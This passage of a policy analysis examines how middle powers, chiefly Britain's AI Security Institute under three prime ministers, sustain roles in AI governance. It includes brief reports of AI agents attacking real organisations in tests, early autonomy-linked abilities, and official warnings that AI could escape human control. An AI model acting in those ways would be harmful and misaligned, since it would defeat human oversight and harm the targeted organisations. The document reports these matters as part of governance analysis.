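South Korea had reason to expect its niche to change with each new president, because presidents serve a single term and like to have a cause of their own. Robertson and Carr mention campaigns on green energy that lasted for one administration. President Lee Myung-bak's "green growth" programme faded after he left office in 2013, but the Global Green Growth Institute he founded in Seoul still exists because other countries had joined it by treaty in 2012.

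South Korea's change of government in 2025 was unusually abrupt. Yoon, a conservative, had hosted both of the country's AI summits in 2024. That December he declared martial law, parliament impeached him, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the election in June and wanted to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

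South Korea's AI institutions survived the change of government from Yoon to Lee. Parliament had passed the AI Framework Act with support from both main parties in December 2024, while Yoon was suspended, and it took effect on schedule under Lee. The AI safety institute stayed in the Network, whose members met in Seoul in July 2026. South Korea also kept working with the Netherlands on military AI, and their second UN resolution passed six months after Lee took office.

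The purpose has mostly survived as well, although the promised grace period means nobody yet knows how firmly Lee's government will enforce the law. Influence has weakened in some areas. Fewer states endorsed the 2026 text on military AI than the one agreed in Seoul, and several companies have neglected the safety promises they made there. The main causes seem to be the United States, which refused to endorse the latest military text, and the companies themselves.

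#### Japan

Japan's Hiroshima process began under Kishida and has continued under two successors. The OECD opened its reporting system to all organisations while Ishiba was in office, and Takaichi's government held the Friends Group meeting in March 2026. The purpose of the process has changed only slightly, and it retains some influence, since leading American developers still file reports.

This is an easy test, because all three prime ministers came from the Liberal Democratic Party and none had a reason to disown the process. It still helps show which parts depend on the Japanese government. If a later government lost interest, OECD staff in Paris could go on collecting company reports, but the Friends Group would be at greater risk because Japan does most of the work of keeping it together.

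#### Canada

A niche can fade without a change of government, as Canada's did. Trudeau was still prime minister in July 2024 when the members of the Global Partnership on AI merged it with the OECD's work, which left Canada without a forum of its own. Little of Canada's national role remained by the time Carney took over.

Carney has kept the Canadian AI safety institute, which opened in Trudeau's last months and wrote part of the Network's 2026 work on testing. In January 2026 he also called for closer cooperation among middle powers in a speech at Davos. Given Canada's history, it seems better to see what follows before counting that as a revival.

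### What seems to help a niche last

These cases suggest six features that may help a niche survive, but there are too few cases to establish any of them, and each feature has a counterexample. Most of the older cases come from two countries, which scholars chose to study partly because their policies had swung so far. Only one of the three AI cases involves a new governing party, which had been in office for eighteen months by December 2026.

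| Feature | Where it may have helped | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | South Korea's AI law took effect under a new president | Five countries gave notice to leave the landmines treaty |
| Cross-party support | Both main South Korean parties had backed that law | Both sides of Australian politics had practised middle power diplomacy, yet Howard cut it back |
| Low cost | Three Japanese prime ministers kept up the Hiroshima process | Leading on the responsibility to protect cost Canada little, yet Harper gave it up |
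| Staff expertise | Australian officials went on running the Australia Group | Australia's diplomats had recent successes behind them in 1996, yet activism still declined |
| Foreign partners who rely on the work | Other states took over the responsibility to protect | Members of the Global Partnership on AI agreed to merge it |
| Secretariat abroad | The OECD runs Japan's reporting system | The Global Partnership's secretariat was already at the OECD, which made it easier to absorb |

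A legal basis probably helps most, because a new government can let a voluntary programme lapse by doing nothing, but it has to persuade parliament to repeal a law or announce publicly that it is leaving a treaty. A legal basis is not essential, though. The Australia Group has lasted since 1985 without a law or treaty, probably because its members find it useful to know what the others are refusing to export.

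Low cost and staff expertise are weaker protection. A finance ministry has little reason to cut a cheap programme, but the programme may also have few defenders. Skilled officials can keep routine work going for years without much attention from ministers, but they cannot launch a campaign their minister does not want. Australia after 1996 roughly fits this pattern.

Foreign partners and a secretariat abroad protect the work better than the influence of the country that began it. The Dutch and the Ghanaians could carry on with the responsibility to protect because it did not belong to Canada, and for the same reason Canada could not easily get it back. The OECD makes the Hiroshima reports less vulnerable to Japanese politics, but companies now deal with the OECD more than with the Japanese government. A government that mainly wants safer AI should welcome this, but one that also wants influence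 has to keep some part of the work that others cannot easily take over.

Some middle powers may not want arrangements that last. A Lowy Institute commentary defends loose coalitions that form around one issue and break up when interests diverge, because countries can adapt them quickly. This flexibility is useful in a field where a test can go out of date within a year. But it also makes it easy for a new government to leave, and a country's partners may not know whether it will still be a member after its next election.

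## Britain's role under Sunak, Starmer and Burnham

Britain has changed prime minister twice since Bletchley. In July 2024 Labour defeated the Conservatives, who had governed for fourteen years, but the AISI kept its department, its chair and most of its work. In July 2026 Burnham took over from Starmer within the same party, and the AISI's department ceased to exist within days. These outcomes suggest that the party in power is not the main influence on Britain's role.

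That department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created in 2023.

| | Sunak | Starmer | Burnham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute from February 2025 | AI Security Institute |
| Department | DSIT | DSIT | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| Budget | £100 million to start the taskforce | £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review | A further £120 million in the October 2026 Budget |
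| Mandate | Severe risks, and social harms such as bias | Severe risks, with more work on crime and none on bias | As under Starmer, plus proposals for international standards |
| Foreign role | Host at Bletchley, co-host in Seoul | Coordinator of the Network, new partnerships | G20 presidency and the Manchester Compact |

### What Sunak left behind

Britain's role began as Rishi Sunak's project. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised "even them". *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, an official letter about a job he took after leaving office, calls him the "driving force" behind the Bletchley summit.

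The institute was eight months old when Sunak lost the election, and because no law protected it, a new minister could have closed it without a vote in Parliament. But it cost little, its staff would have been hard to replace, and Labour had campaigned on binding rules for the companies whose models the institute tested. A government planning to regulate those companies had no reason to get rid of the only officials who understood their models.

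Labour chose to keep the AISI even though it was willing to cut other AI spending. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of Conservative computing projects, saying nobody had set aside the money for them. These included a supercomputer in Edinburgh, which Labour later revived.

### Growth under Starmer

Starmer's main interest in AI was economic. His government asked Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which appeared in January 2025 with 50 recommendations. The best-known were to increase the state's AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and to create "AI growth zones", where developers could get planning permission and electricity for data centres more quickly.

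The plan also recommended continued support for the institute, but it gave ministers a different reason to value it. Kyle told the Munich Security Conference the following month that Britain would reject "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and build one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation. He added that companies would use AI only if they trusted it. Sunak's government had focused on severe risks and used the prospect of growth to reassure people. Kyle put growth first and treated testing as a way to encourage people to adopt AI.

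The AISI's published work shows little sign of the pressure to sound reassuring that a testing body with that purpose might feel. The new priorities did not leave it short of money either. The institute clearly grew under Starmer, although the £100 million and £240 million in the table cover different periods and so do not give a growth rate.

### From Safety to Security

Kyle renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit where Britain and the United States had refused to sign the final statement. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the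 Home Office, and closer links with the Ministry of Defence's scientists.

When Sunak launched the institute, his government said it would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI. Kyle's changes removed the bias end of that range. He said the staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counts as discrimination. He has a point about freedom of speech, where people disagree about the right answer. His argument is weaker for bias, because a tester can measure whether a model rejects women more often than equally qualified men without settling any political dispute.

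In the same government release, Kyle promises that the institute's work "won't change". The release also announces a new team and drops a subject from that work, so he must have meant that most of it would continue.

### Was it a sharp turn?

Rachovitsa argues that Britain turned sharply away from AI safety in 2025 to match American priorities. She credits it with earlier contributions, including the summit, the scientific report, the institute and help in negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. She also credits the Alan Turing Institute with creating a method of assessing AI's impact for the Council.

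Her evidence for the turn starts with the refusal in Paris and the institute's change of name. The Americans renamed their own institute in June. She then notes that references to "societal impacts" in the British institute's public materials became "societal resilience", and that phrases about unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare disappeared. She concludes that both bodies now deal only with security risks. Officials in Washington call other risks hypothetical, but she warns that these risks will stay hypothetical for as long as nobody funds research into them.

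AISI's work on loss of control contradicts her. In the speech announcing the institute's new name, Kyle said its scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He later told Parliament, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Research and funding followed. In March 2025 AISI set out its approach to technical solutions for loss of control. That July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million from the government and partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Canada's safety institute. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and most of it has nothing to do with criminals or hostile states.

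The institute continued to work on safety after that. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that by December 2025 the institute had found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, though only in tightly controlled experiments.

Rachovitsa is more accurate about harm to society, although she overstates her case here too. In April 2025 the AISI announced 20 grants for research on "systemic safety", or how institutions and infrastructure can withstand the spread of AI. It had opened the competition for them in October 2024, so the grants partly reflect plans made before the renaming. But the institute also kept a team on societal resilience. Andrew Strait led that team until August 2026, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico article. The institute stopped examining bias and discrimination,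 which was a real loss. Britain's equality and data protection regulators can still act against a discriminatory system, but they lack the AISI's access to models before release.

The institute therefore kept its purpose, in a narrower form, after the change of governing party. The new wording still mattered abroad, because most governments saw the institute's new name and Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration but did not know about the grants. Some of them reasonably concluded that Britain was following Washington.

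The source of Britain's influence also shifted under Starmer, from hosting summits to the institute's results. He hosted no AI summit, and the series focused less on safety, but foreign governments became more interested in the institute's findings. According to Reuters, Kendall told reporters that many countries had asked to learn from the institute's methods after it reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. She had an interest in saying so, but the agreements with Australia and Germany over the next two months support her claim.

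### How Burnham reorganised AI policy

Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not regard AI as a priority in itself as he prepared to take office, even though the American export controls of June 2026 had alarmed experts in other countries. A week into the job, Burnham posted a video asking whether AI could build a train. According to a Greek account of Politico's reporting, people in the technology industry mocked the video, and Burnham has admitted that he needed some persuading to give AI its own minister at Cabinet.

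Even so, he reorganised AI policy almost at once. He abolished DSIT and divided its work among three parts of government:

- Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department.
- The Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, went to the culture department.
- AI strategy and the AISI went to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

Kanishka Narayan, until then a junior minister, began attending Cabinet without becoming a full member. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced an AI taskforce four days after Burnham took office. Its chair, Lord Vallance, is a former chief scientific adviser and science minister best known for the Vaccines Taskforce, which supplied Britain during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government wants the new taskforce, like that one, to be a small unit with clear backing from the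 prime minister.

The taskforce's job is to spread AI through public services and increase growth, which were also Starmer's goals. The government's announcement mentions the AISI in only one sentence, near the end. Readers in July could not have predicted from it that the prime minister would soon warn of a dangerous tipping point.

The decision to abolish DSIT seems to have had little to do with AI safety. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reports that the plan began inside the Cabinet Office before Burnham's team approved it, and that it largely reversed one of Starmer's first reforms, which had made DSIT the government's digital centre.

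#### The objections and the government's case

The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought the change was a mistake. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that DSIT had been a rare example of a well-planned department. It brought related subjects together, businesses and scientists liked it, and it had just recovered from the disruption of being set up. Breaking up a department can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. Dunlop also doubts that moving AI to the centre of government will make other departments adopt it, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to do this from the Cabinet Office.

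Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee that oversaw DSIT, similarly feared that the departments inheriting its work might lack the capacity to give it proper attention (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). A consultant quoted in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) expected to get no work done with the government before September or October. But the article also quotes Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, who listed low morale, constant restructuring and too much faith in American technology companies among DSIT's faults.

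Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, made the government's case in a written statement. She said that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of all future industry, culture and public services. On this view, a separate technology department confines the subject to one part of government when every department should deal with it.

That is a reasonable argument for breaking up DSIT, but it does not explain why Burnham centralised AI while dispersing everything else. The division of responsibilities is also untidy. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the head of the civil service, but Vallance, its chair, reports directly to the prime minister. The business department oversees AI adoption, and the culture department runs the government's own AI incubator. Ball thinks it is unclear how much of this Narayan will control day to day.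 Dunlop's request for clearer responsibilities seems justified.

The AISI was one of the few parts of DSIT that probably gained. It moved as a whole, kept its staff and came under the prime minister's own office. It needed access to decision-makers more than it needed DSIT's links with universities and industry. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes Burnham as saying in September that Narayan's place at Cabinet had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government. By then Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and the government needed a minister who could raise the subject with the prime minister.

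### The people who stayed

Continuity in staff helps explain why the institute survived so easily. Sunak had chosen Ian Hogarth to lead the original taskforce. The Labour government could have replaced him with an ally, but he was still the institute's chair when Kyle renamed it.

Clifford's work changed with the government's priorities. He organised a summit on catastrophic risk for Sunak and wrote a growth plan for Starmer, then served as Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities for several months before leaving in 2025. Clifford was an investor, while his successor, Jade Leung of the AISI, is a specialist in testing models.

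Henry de Zoete is the clearest case of someone whose expertise mattered more than his politics. He worked for the Conservative minister Michael Gove and advised Sunak on AI during the preparations for Bletchley. Under Burnham, a Labour prime minister, he is a director of the AISI, and his name is on the letter behind Burnham's main foreign policy initiative on AI.

Narayan's career shows continuity within Labour. He entered Parliament in 2024, became AI minister under Starmer in September 2025, and kept responsibility for AI when Burnham abolished his department. Most of the other ministers had gone by then. Neither Kyle nor Kendall was technology secretary for much more than a year, and nobody now holds that title.

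Keeping the same people involved can help an institution survive without keeping it independent. Sunak later advised Anthropic, one of the companies his institute had been set up to examine. The official letter on that appointment dealt with the risks arising from his decisions about the industry as prime minister. Few people in Britain understand frontier AI, and many of them move between government and the developers.

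### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published their letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Its main conclusion was the warning about losing control of AI that Burnham read to the Commons Liaison Committee. The directors said they remained "highly uncertain" about this. They were more definite about current safety techniques, writing that there was "no reliable evidence" these would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

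The warning rested on developers' use of AI for a growing share of the work on their next models, which brought recursive self-improvement closer, and on the AISI's own tests, which showed capabilities rising more quickly. ITPro reports that the doubling time for cyber tasks had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then had improved faster still. But a model that is good at breaking into computers is not necessarily good at designing a better model, so the cyber results support the letter's general concern more than its specific point about self-improvement.

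Burnham had asked for the letter. According to the Greek account, a person familiar with the matter told Politico that he wanted the institute's most serious concerns in writing before he appeared before the committee. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week had convinced him that the danger was immediate. His request does not make the letter wrong, and the institute's directors were careful about what they did not know. But now that the institute is outside DSIT, a prime minister can more easily decide when its scientists speak. If findings keep appearing on days that suit Downing Street, other governments may start to treat them as British policy rather than evidence.

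On the same day, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered other countries the AISI's expertise. The institute was also to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami later in December. The government said the October Budget had put £500 million into testing frontier AI and related work, but that figure includes cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so it is not the AISI's budget.

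### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree the Manchester Compact at its leaders' summit in Greater Manchester, where he used to be mayor, on 27 and 28 November 2027. Its four guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for public benefit. According to Politico's sources, he and his staff were still working on them over the weekend before the hearing. The guardrails seem unfinished, as they do not define a serious incident, specify who counts as an independent expert, or set out what should happen to a developer that refuses a check. Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs the parliamentary group on AI, said that they needed a great deal of work.

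Kendall told Politico that Starmer's government had discussed putting AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency before Burnham took office. Yet in the official announcement of the venue, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised to "reinforce global economic stability" and did not mention AI. Burnham made the commitment publicly at the United Nations on 22 September.

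In that speech he took the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis as his model. According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), he explained that small working groups had agreed on principles in 2008, which each country then put into practice itself. Britain last held the G20 presidency during that crisis, when Gordon Brown hosted the 2009 London summit and leaders pledged an additional $1.1 trillion for the world economy.

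The comparison is partly encouraging because it shows that the G20 can act quickly when its members are frightened. But in 2009 every member was already losing money and had legal power over its own banks, whereas most G20 governments have no frontier AI developer to supervise. If they apply the guardrails at home and the United States does not, the companies that matter most will be largely unaffected.

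The timetable is another problem. Burnham told the committee the world could not wait until November 2027, but his proposed agreement is due that month. Officials did not expect a separate session on technology in Miami, where the war in Ukraine was likely to dominate. Jonathan Black, a former British negotiator at the G20, told Politico that the first meetings of leaders' representatives, between December and March, usually settle what a summit will try to agree. Britain therefore has only a few months to turn four broad principles into a text others can negotiate.

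Some British officials have a more modest plan in two stages. The G20 would begin with technical standards. Many of these already exist in draft, and companies could largely supervise their own compliance. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, if at all, because the officials expect the United States, China or both to resist it. Technical standards would make good use of the AISI, but self-supervision would not satisfy Burnham's demand for independent checks. According to Chatham House, Narayan said in October that ministers would consider legislation to make developers report serious incidents. If Britain passed such a law before the summit, it could show other countries how one of the guardrails works.

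### How other G20 members have responded

By early December 2026, no other G20 government appeared to have responded directly to the Compact. Their earlier positions give some idea of what Burnham can expect.

The United States had already used its own G20 presidency to promote the opposite approach. On 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. Within days all of them had endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise governments to make separate rules for each sector and avoid creating AI regulators, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Britain's endorsement came less than three weeks before Burnham's speech at the UN. The principles are not binding, and international standards do not require a new regulator,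 so the two positions are formally compatible. But American negotiators can now remind Britain that it has endorsed a lighter approach.

Agreement on the Carolina Principles was also weaker than the unanimous vote suggests. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, supported innovation but warned of recent attacks by uncontrolled models and urged close international coordination. Later that month Australia, Canada and the EU, all G20 members, joined the Norwegian and Finnish call for controls on frontier models. They are natural supporters of the Compact, although they may wonder why Britain did not sign the call for controls.

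India might claim to have had the idea first. *India's message clear, trade should be trusted* (Mohan, 2025) reports that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, proposed a global compact on AI at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, with effective human oversight and a ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. His version also favoured open-source models and sharing the benefits more widely. Britain would probably have to include some of this to win Indian support, but open models are hard to reconcile with strict human control.

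China's attitude is harder to predict. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is", so China may be more receptive than the United States. But China also endorsed the Carolina Principles, and its leaders may prefer to work through the organisation they founded in July.

The G20 can adopt a declaration without the United States, as it did at the Johannesburg summit, which the United States boycotted. Argentina also withdrew from those negotiations, and the White House accused South Africa of misusing its presidency. Burnham could try the same, and one senior figure told Politico that Britain should build something like a coalition of the willing. A text without American support would still help the other members coordinate, but it would do little to control the developers, and it might lead to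 the AISI losing the access to models that it regained in October.

Britain's best chance of getting round this may be to present parts of the Compact as a wider version of what American companies have already promised. On 3 December the White House met six companies to discuss an accord they had signed with the Trump administration. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have board committees review their compliance. This resembles Burnham's guardrail on independent checks, except that the companies choose their own auditors. Trump dislikes international rules, but his administration evidently does not object to all outside scrutiny.

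### Party, people, Washington and the technology

Which party was in power explains very little of what happened. The largest cut in scope came under Labour, but it removed bias and discrimination, which Labour governments have traditionally cared about more than Conservative ones. The most ambitious diplomacy since Bletchley has come from another Labour prime minister, whose first announcements on AI were about growth. Computer Weekly quotes a defender of DSIT who described its record as something that "both parties built", which is also true of the AISI.

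Individuals had more effect on Britain's foreign role than on the institute. The Bletchley summit might not have happened without Sunak, and Starmer seems unlikely to have chosen the same subject. Politico's sources credit several people with changing Burnham's mind, including Carney, President Emmanuel Macron of France, British intelligence officials and the King. The institute went on testing models under all three prime ministers, much as Australian officials kept the Australia Group running after 1996.

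American policy has mostly affected how far Britain goes and how it describes its work. The AI Security Institute got its new name a month after Trump returned to office and in the same week as Vance's speech in Paris, which makes American influence likely, though Kyle never said so. This caution continued under Burnham. An Armenian-language article on mitk.am in September 2026 cites a person familiar with the government's thinking, who said it wanted more international cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements would alienate the White House. On the day of his UN speech, Burnham also announced a partnership on military AI between the two countries' defence ministries, according to The Business Times.

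But progress in AI is a better explanation than US influence for why Burnham took up AI safety at all, since Trump had rejected the idea of guardrails. Between July and November, AI agents attacked real organisations during British tests, attackers using AI disrupted the benefits system, and the number of AI-assisted attacks reported in November exceeded the total for the previous six months. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since he became prime minister.

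AI had also advanced quickly under Starmer without prompting a comparable initiative. Advances seem to change British policy only when they cause trouble that a prime minister cannot ignore and officials have an explanation and a proposal ready. The AISI could supply both in November 2026 because two earlier governments had paid for three years of testing. The same pattern is a weakness in Burnham's plan, because the negotiations will take a year and his interest in AI is four months old and owes much to one bad week.

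## Whether a governance niche is worth seeking

Britain has kept its testing institute through three prime ministers, but a role can last without being worth its cost. The case for a middle power to seek a governance niche rests on four premises:

1. The risks of advanced AI cross borders.
2. Great powers and frontier developers respond to evidence, meetings and norms that other countries supply.
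3. A middle power can supply these at a cost it can bear.
4. The return is greater than the same money and attention would bring elsewhere.

Hardly anyone disputes that the risks cross borders. Critics dispute the other premises, and some want to spend the money on things that would also need a lot of testing.

### Risks that cross borders

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity because of leaps in AI models they did not build. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, is more pessimistic. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that countries without frontier models will by default take on all the risk and get very little of the benefit.

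In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht describes two main risks to middle powers. The first is that criminals will target their rich populations, which their governments have been slow to prepare for. The second is that they will lack tax revenue if AI systems take over much of the paid work. The United States can tax the companies that profit and support the people who lose their jobs, but a country that imports the models has no such companies to tax.

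Leicht accepts the first premise more fully than many people who favour niches, but he draws a different conclusion from it. If the danger will arrive whatever a middle power says abroad, he argues, the country should prepare at home. He wants governments to fund defensive technologies so that these develop faster than the means of attack, and he thinks Europe's rearmament is a good opportunity to do so. He thinks Europe, unlike Washington, cannot respond to misuse by regulating the models, so it has to pay for defences.

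A country can work on both testing and defence, and testing helps with defence. After the AISI tested Mythos in April 2026, for example, British ministers could tell businesses what kind of attack to expect.

### Whether Washington and the developers respond

Leicht mainly argues against the belief that middle powers can change how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He thinks the EU's AI Act is the best attempt so far and expects it to fail when it matters. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement. He considers the safety chapter of its code of practice well designed, but he predicts that any developer that finds a rule too burdensome will ask the US administration to fight it. He also doubts that the code yields enough information beyond what Californian law already requires to justify the effort.

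Leicht argues that foreign rules work best when few people notice them. European officials wrote their data protection law while technology policy was still a specialist subject, and companies had built their systems around the law before it met much political resistance. AI policy is no longer a specialist subject. Leicht expects that even a Democratic president would not invite Europe to keep regulating American AI companies.

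Leicht is even more critical of treaties. Campaigners have called at the UN for "red lines", or limits on AI that no country should cross, and hope that governments will turn to these limits once the public is alarmed. Leicht replies that the UN can do nothing about an issue when a major power objects. He credits two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, with describing honestly what real pressure would require. In their plan, middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure in the United States. He thinks this shows why the whole approach is hopeless, since every member of such an alliance would gain by leaving it.

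He adds that these efforts do harm, because AI safety advocates in the United States now have to deny that they are importing European rules, and middle-power governments stop listening to experts who want to spend scarce national leverage on a global cause.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) is nearly as pessimistic. It describes international coordination on AI as "close to impossible" at present, because the United States and China put national advantage first. It still recommends that governments and companies prepare for a crisis caused by AI, so that they know what to ask for when attitudes change.

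Much of what happened later in 2026 supports Leicht. Washington cut off its allies in June without consulting them, and in September the G20 endorsed American principles that advise against new AI regulators. But his argument is mainly about forcing developers to do things, which the AISI has no power to do. It finds flaws that companies want to fix, and OpenAI acknowledges having made improvements as a result. Leicht's own point about visibility favours this kind of work, because few politicians will object when a company repairs a safeguard. Such influence tends to run out when the advice becomes expensive to follow, and there is still no well-documented case of the AISI delaying a release.

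A niche may also be worth having if other middle powers listen, even if Washington does not. Leicht gives the best argument for this in an earlier essay, *The Awareness Gap*, complaining that most advanced economies underestimated how fast AI was moving. When the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, the decision threatened India's plans for computing power and split the EU between tiers, yet neither protested at the highest level. Among middle powers, only the United Arab Emirates negotiated seriously. Visits from the heads of AI companies had made many European policymakers more sceptical, because they suspected a sales pitch.

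Leicht thought Britain was "uniquely aware" of what was coming and well connected to other governments. A state institute with nothing to sell is more believable than a chief executive. If its findings persuade Germany or Australia to protect hospitals sooner, Britain's niche does some good even if it changes nothing in California. Kendall's account of foreign interest in the Mythos tests suggests that governments listen, though there is no clear example of a government changing its policy as a result.

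The argument for preparing British tests and draft standards before a crisis is weaker. A crisis might make Washington grateful for them, but it might also make Washington more secretive, as happened in June because officials feared a jailbroken Fable.

### Whether one country is enough

The AISI costs Britain roughly £1 per resident a year, which any middle power could afford. The diplomatic burden is harder to measure. Restoring the institute's access in the autumn took lobbying by ministers, and in return Britain may have had to be more careful about what it said to Washington.

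Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, warned against this position in his speech at Davos on 20 January 2026 (Carney, 2026, *Davos 2026*). He argued that a middle power negotiating alone with a much stronger state has to accept what it is offered. Middle powers then "compete with each other to be the most accommodating", which he described as performing sovereignty while accepting subordination. He proposed forming different coalitions for different issues, with partners who share enough interests to act together. He added that sharing the cost of resilience would be cheaper than having every country build its own fortress. On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the companies that run the largest data centres.

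Britain's October arrangement with Washington fits his description uncomfortably well. Britain negotiated alone for access that its neighbours lack.

Others have turned Carney's appeal into plans for AI. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU form a club with countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea to share the cost of developing advanced models. It counts 73 leading models from the United States and China in 2024, against 13 from the rest of the world. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests smaller groups, such as India, France and Japan, which could credibly threaten to switch to open-weight models if Washington restricted access to American ones. The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI, middle powers must find a workaround* (2026) reports that Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, said dependence on American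 or Chinese giants left Britain vulnerable.

On this view, a single-country niche is too weak because the stronger power can always take away what the niche depends on. That is true of the AISI's access to models. But coalitions have problems too. Patrick recalls that France and Germany launched an Alliance for Multilateralism in 2019. Some forty countries attended the opening event, but the alliance failed because some American allies worried about offending Washington, many governments that were not fully democratic felt unwelcome, and the project seemed too European. More recently, the United States cut its voluntary contributions to UN humanitarian work from nearly $9.9 billion to $2 billion, and no other donor filled the gap. Patrick supports middle-power coalitions but calls AI a "tricky" subject for them.

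A coalition to build AI would also face attempts to break it up. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht expects Washington to offer individual members data centres and exemptions from export controls if they leave, and he gives Britain as an example of a country that might accept. He would not count on Britain, Japan or South Korea to join. He wants any members to commit most of their money and staff at the start so that they would lose a lot by leaving.

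The coalitions that exist so far are smaller. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to expand research and address skills shortages, as CityNews' *Canada and Germany sign declaration of intent to grow AI field together* (2026) reports. Both governments also backed the Canadian developer Cohere's purchase of its German counterpart Aleph Alpha, which created a company worth around $20 billion, according to Outlook India's *Mark Carney Warns Foreign AI Dependence Puts Canada's Sovereignty At Risk*. Two governments with compatible companies could agree on this fairly easily, but seven or more would find it much harder.

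Coalitions and niches are largely compatible. Patrick thinks each coalition member should bring resources that make a difference, and a niche can provide them. For example, a bloc that threatens to switch to open-weight models needs to know how far behind those models are, which the AISI measures. Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, similarly wants middle powers to build their own strength while cooperating in new networks. The coalition argument is therefore best read as advice on how to use a niche. It does count against British negotiators securing privileged access only for Britain and leaving other countries to negotiate their own.

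### Sovereign AI

Some critics accept that testing is useful but would rather spend the money on reducing dependence. Varela Sandoval and colleagues, whose research paper for Chatham House makes the fullest case, define sovereign AI strategies as those that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. They do not expect any middle power to become fully independent. They describe four approaches, each with a cost:

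- Specialise in one part of the supply chain, as Taiwan has done in making chips. This takes heavy investment and a good guess about what the industry will need in ten years.
- Align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has done with the United States in exchange for chips and data centres. The junior partner has little room for manoeuvre if the other side's priorities change.
- Share the costs and the decisions with other countries, as EU members do. This makes it harder to isolate any one of them, but most of them still rely on American cloud companies.
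- Hedge by combining products from several countries, as Japan does. This requires skilled buyers and can make every supplier suspicious.

Britain offers evidence for their argument, because its expertise in testing did not prevent a series of setbacks. They describe the sale of DeepMind to Google in 2014, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss, and would give governments the power to block such deals. Britain then mostly aligned itself with Washington. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says that a technology agreement with the United States, announced with £150 billion of promised investment, is now reportedly on hold. Leicht recalls that American negotiators had brought food safety standards into the talks.

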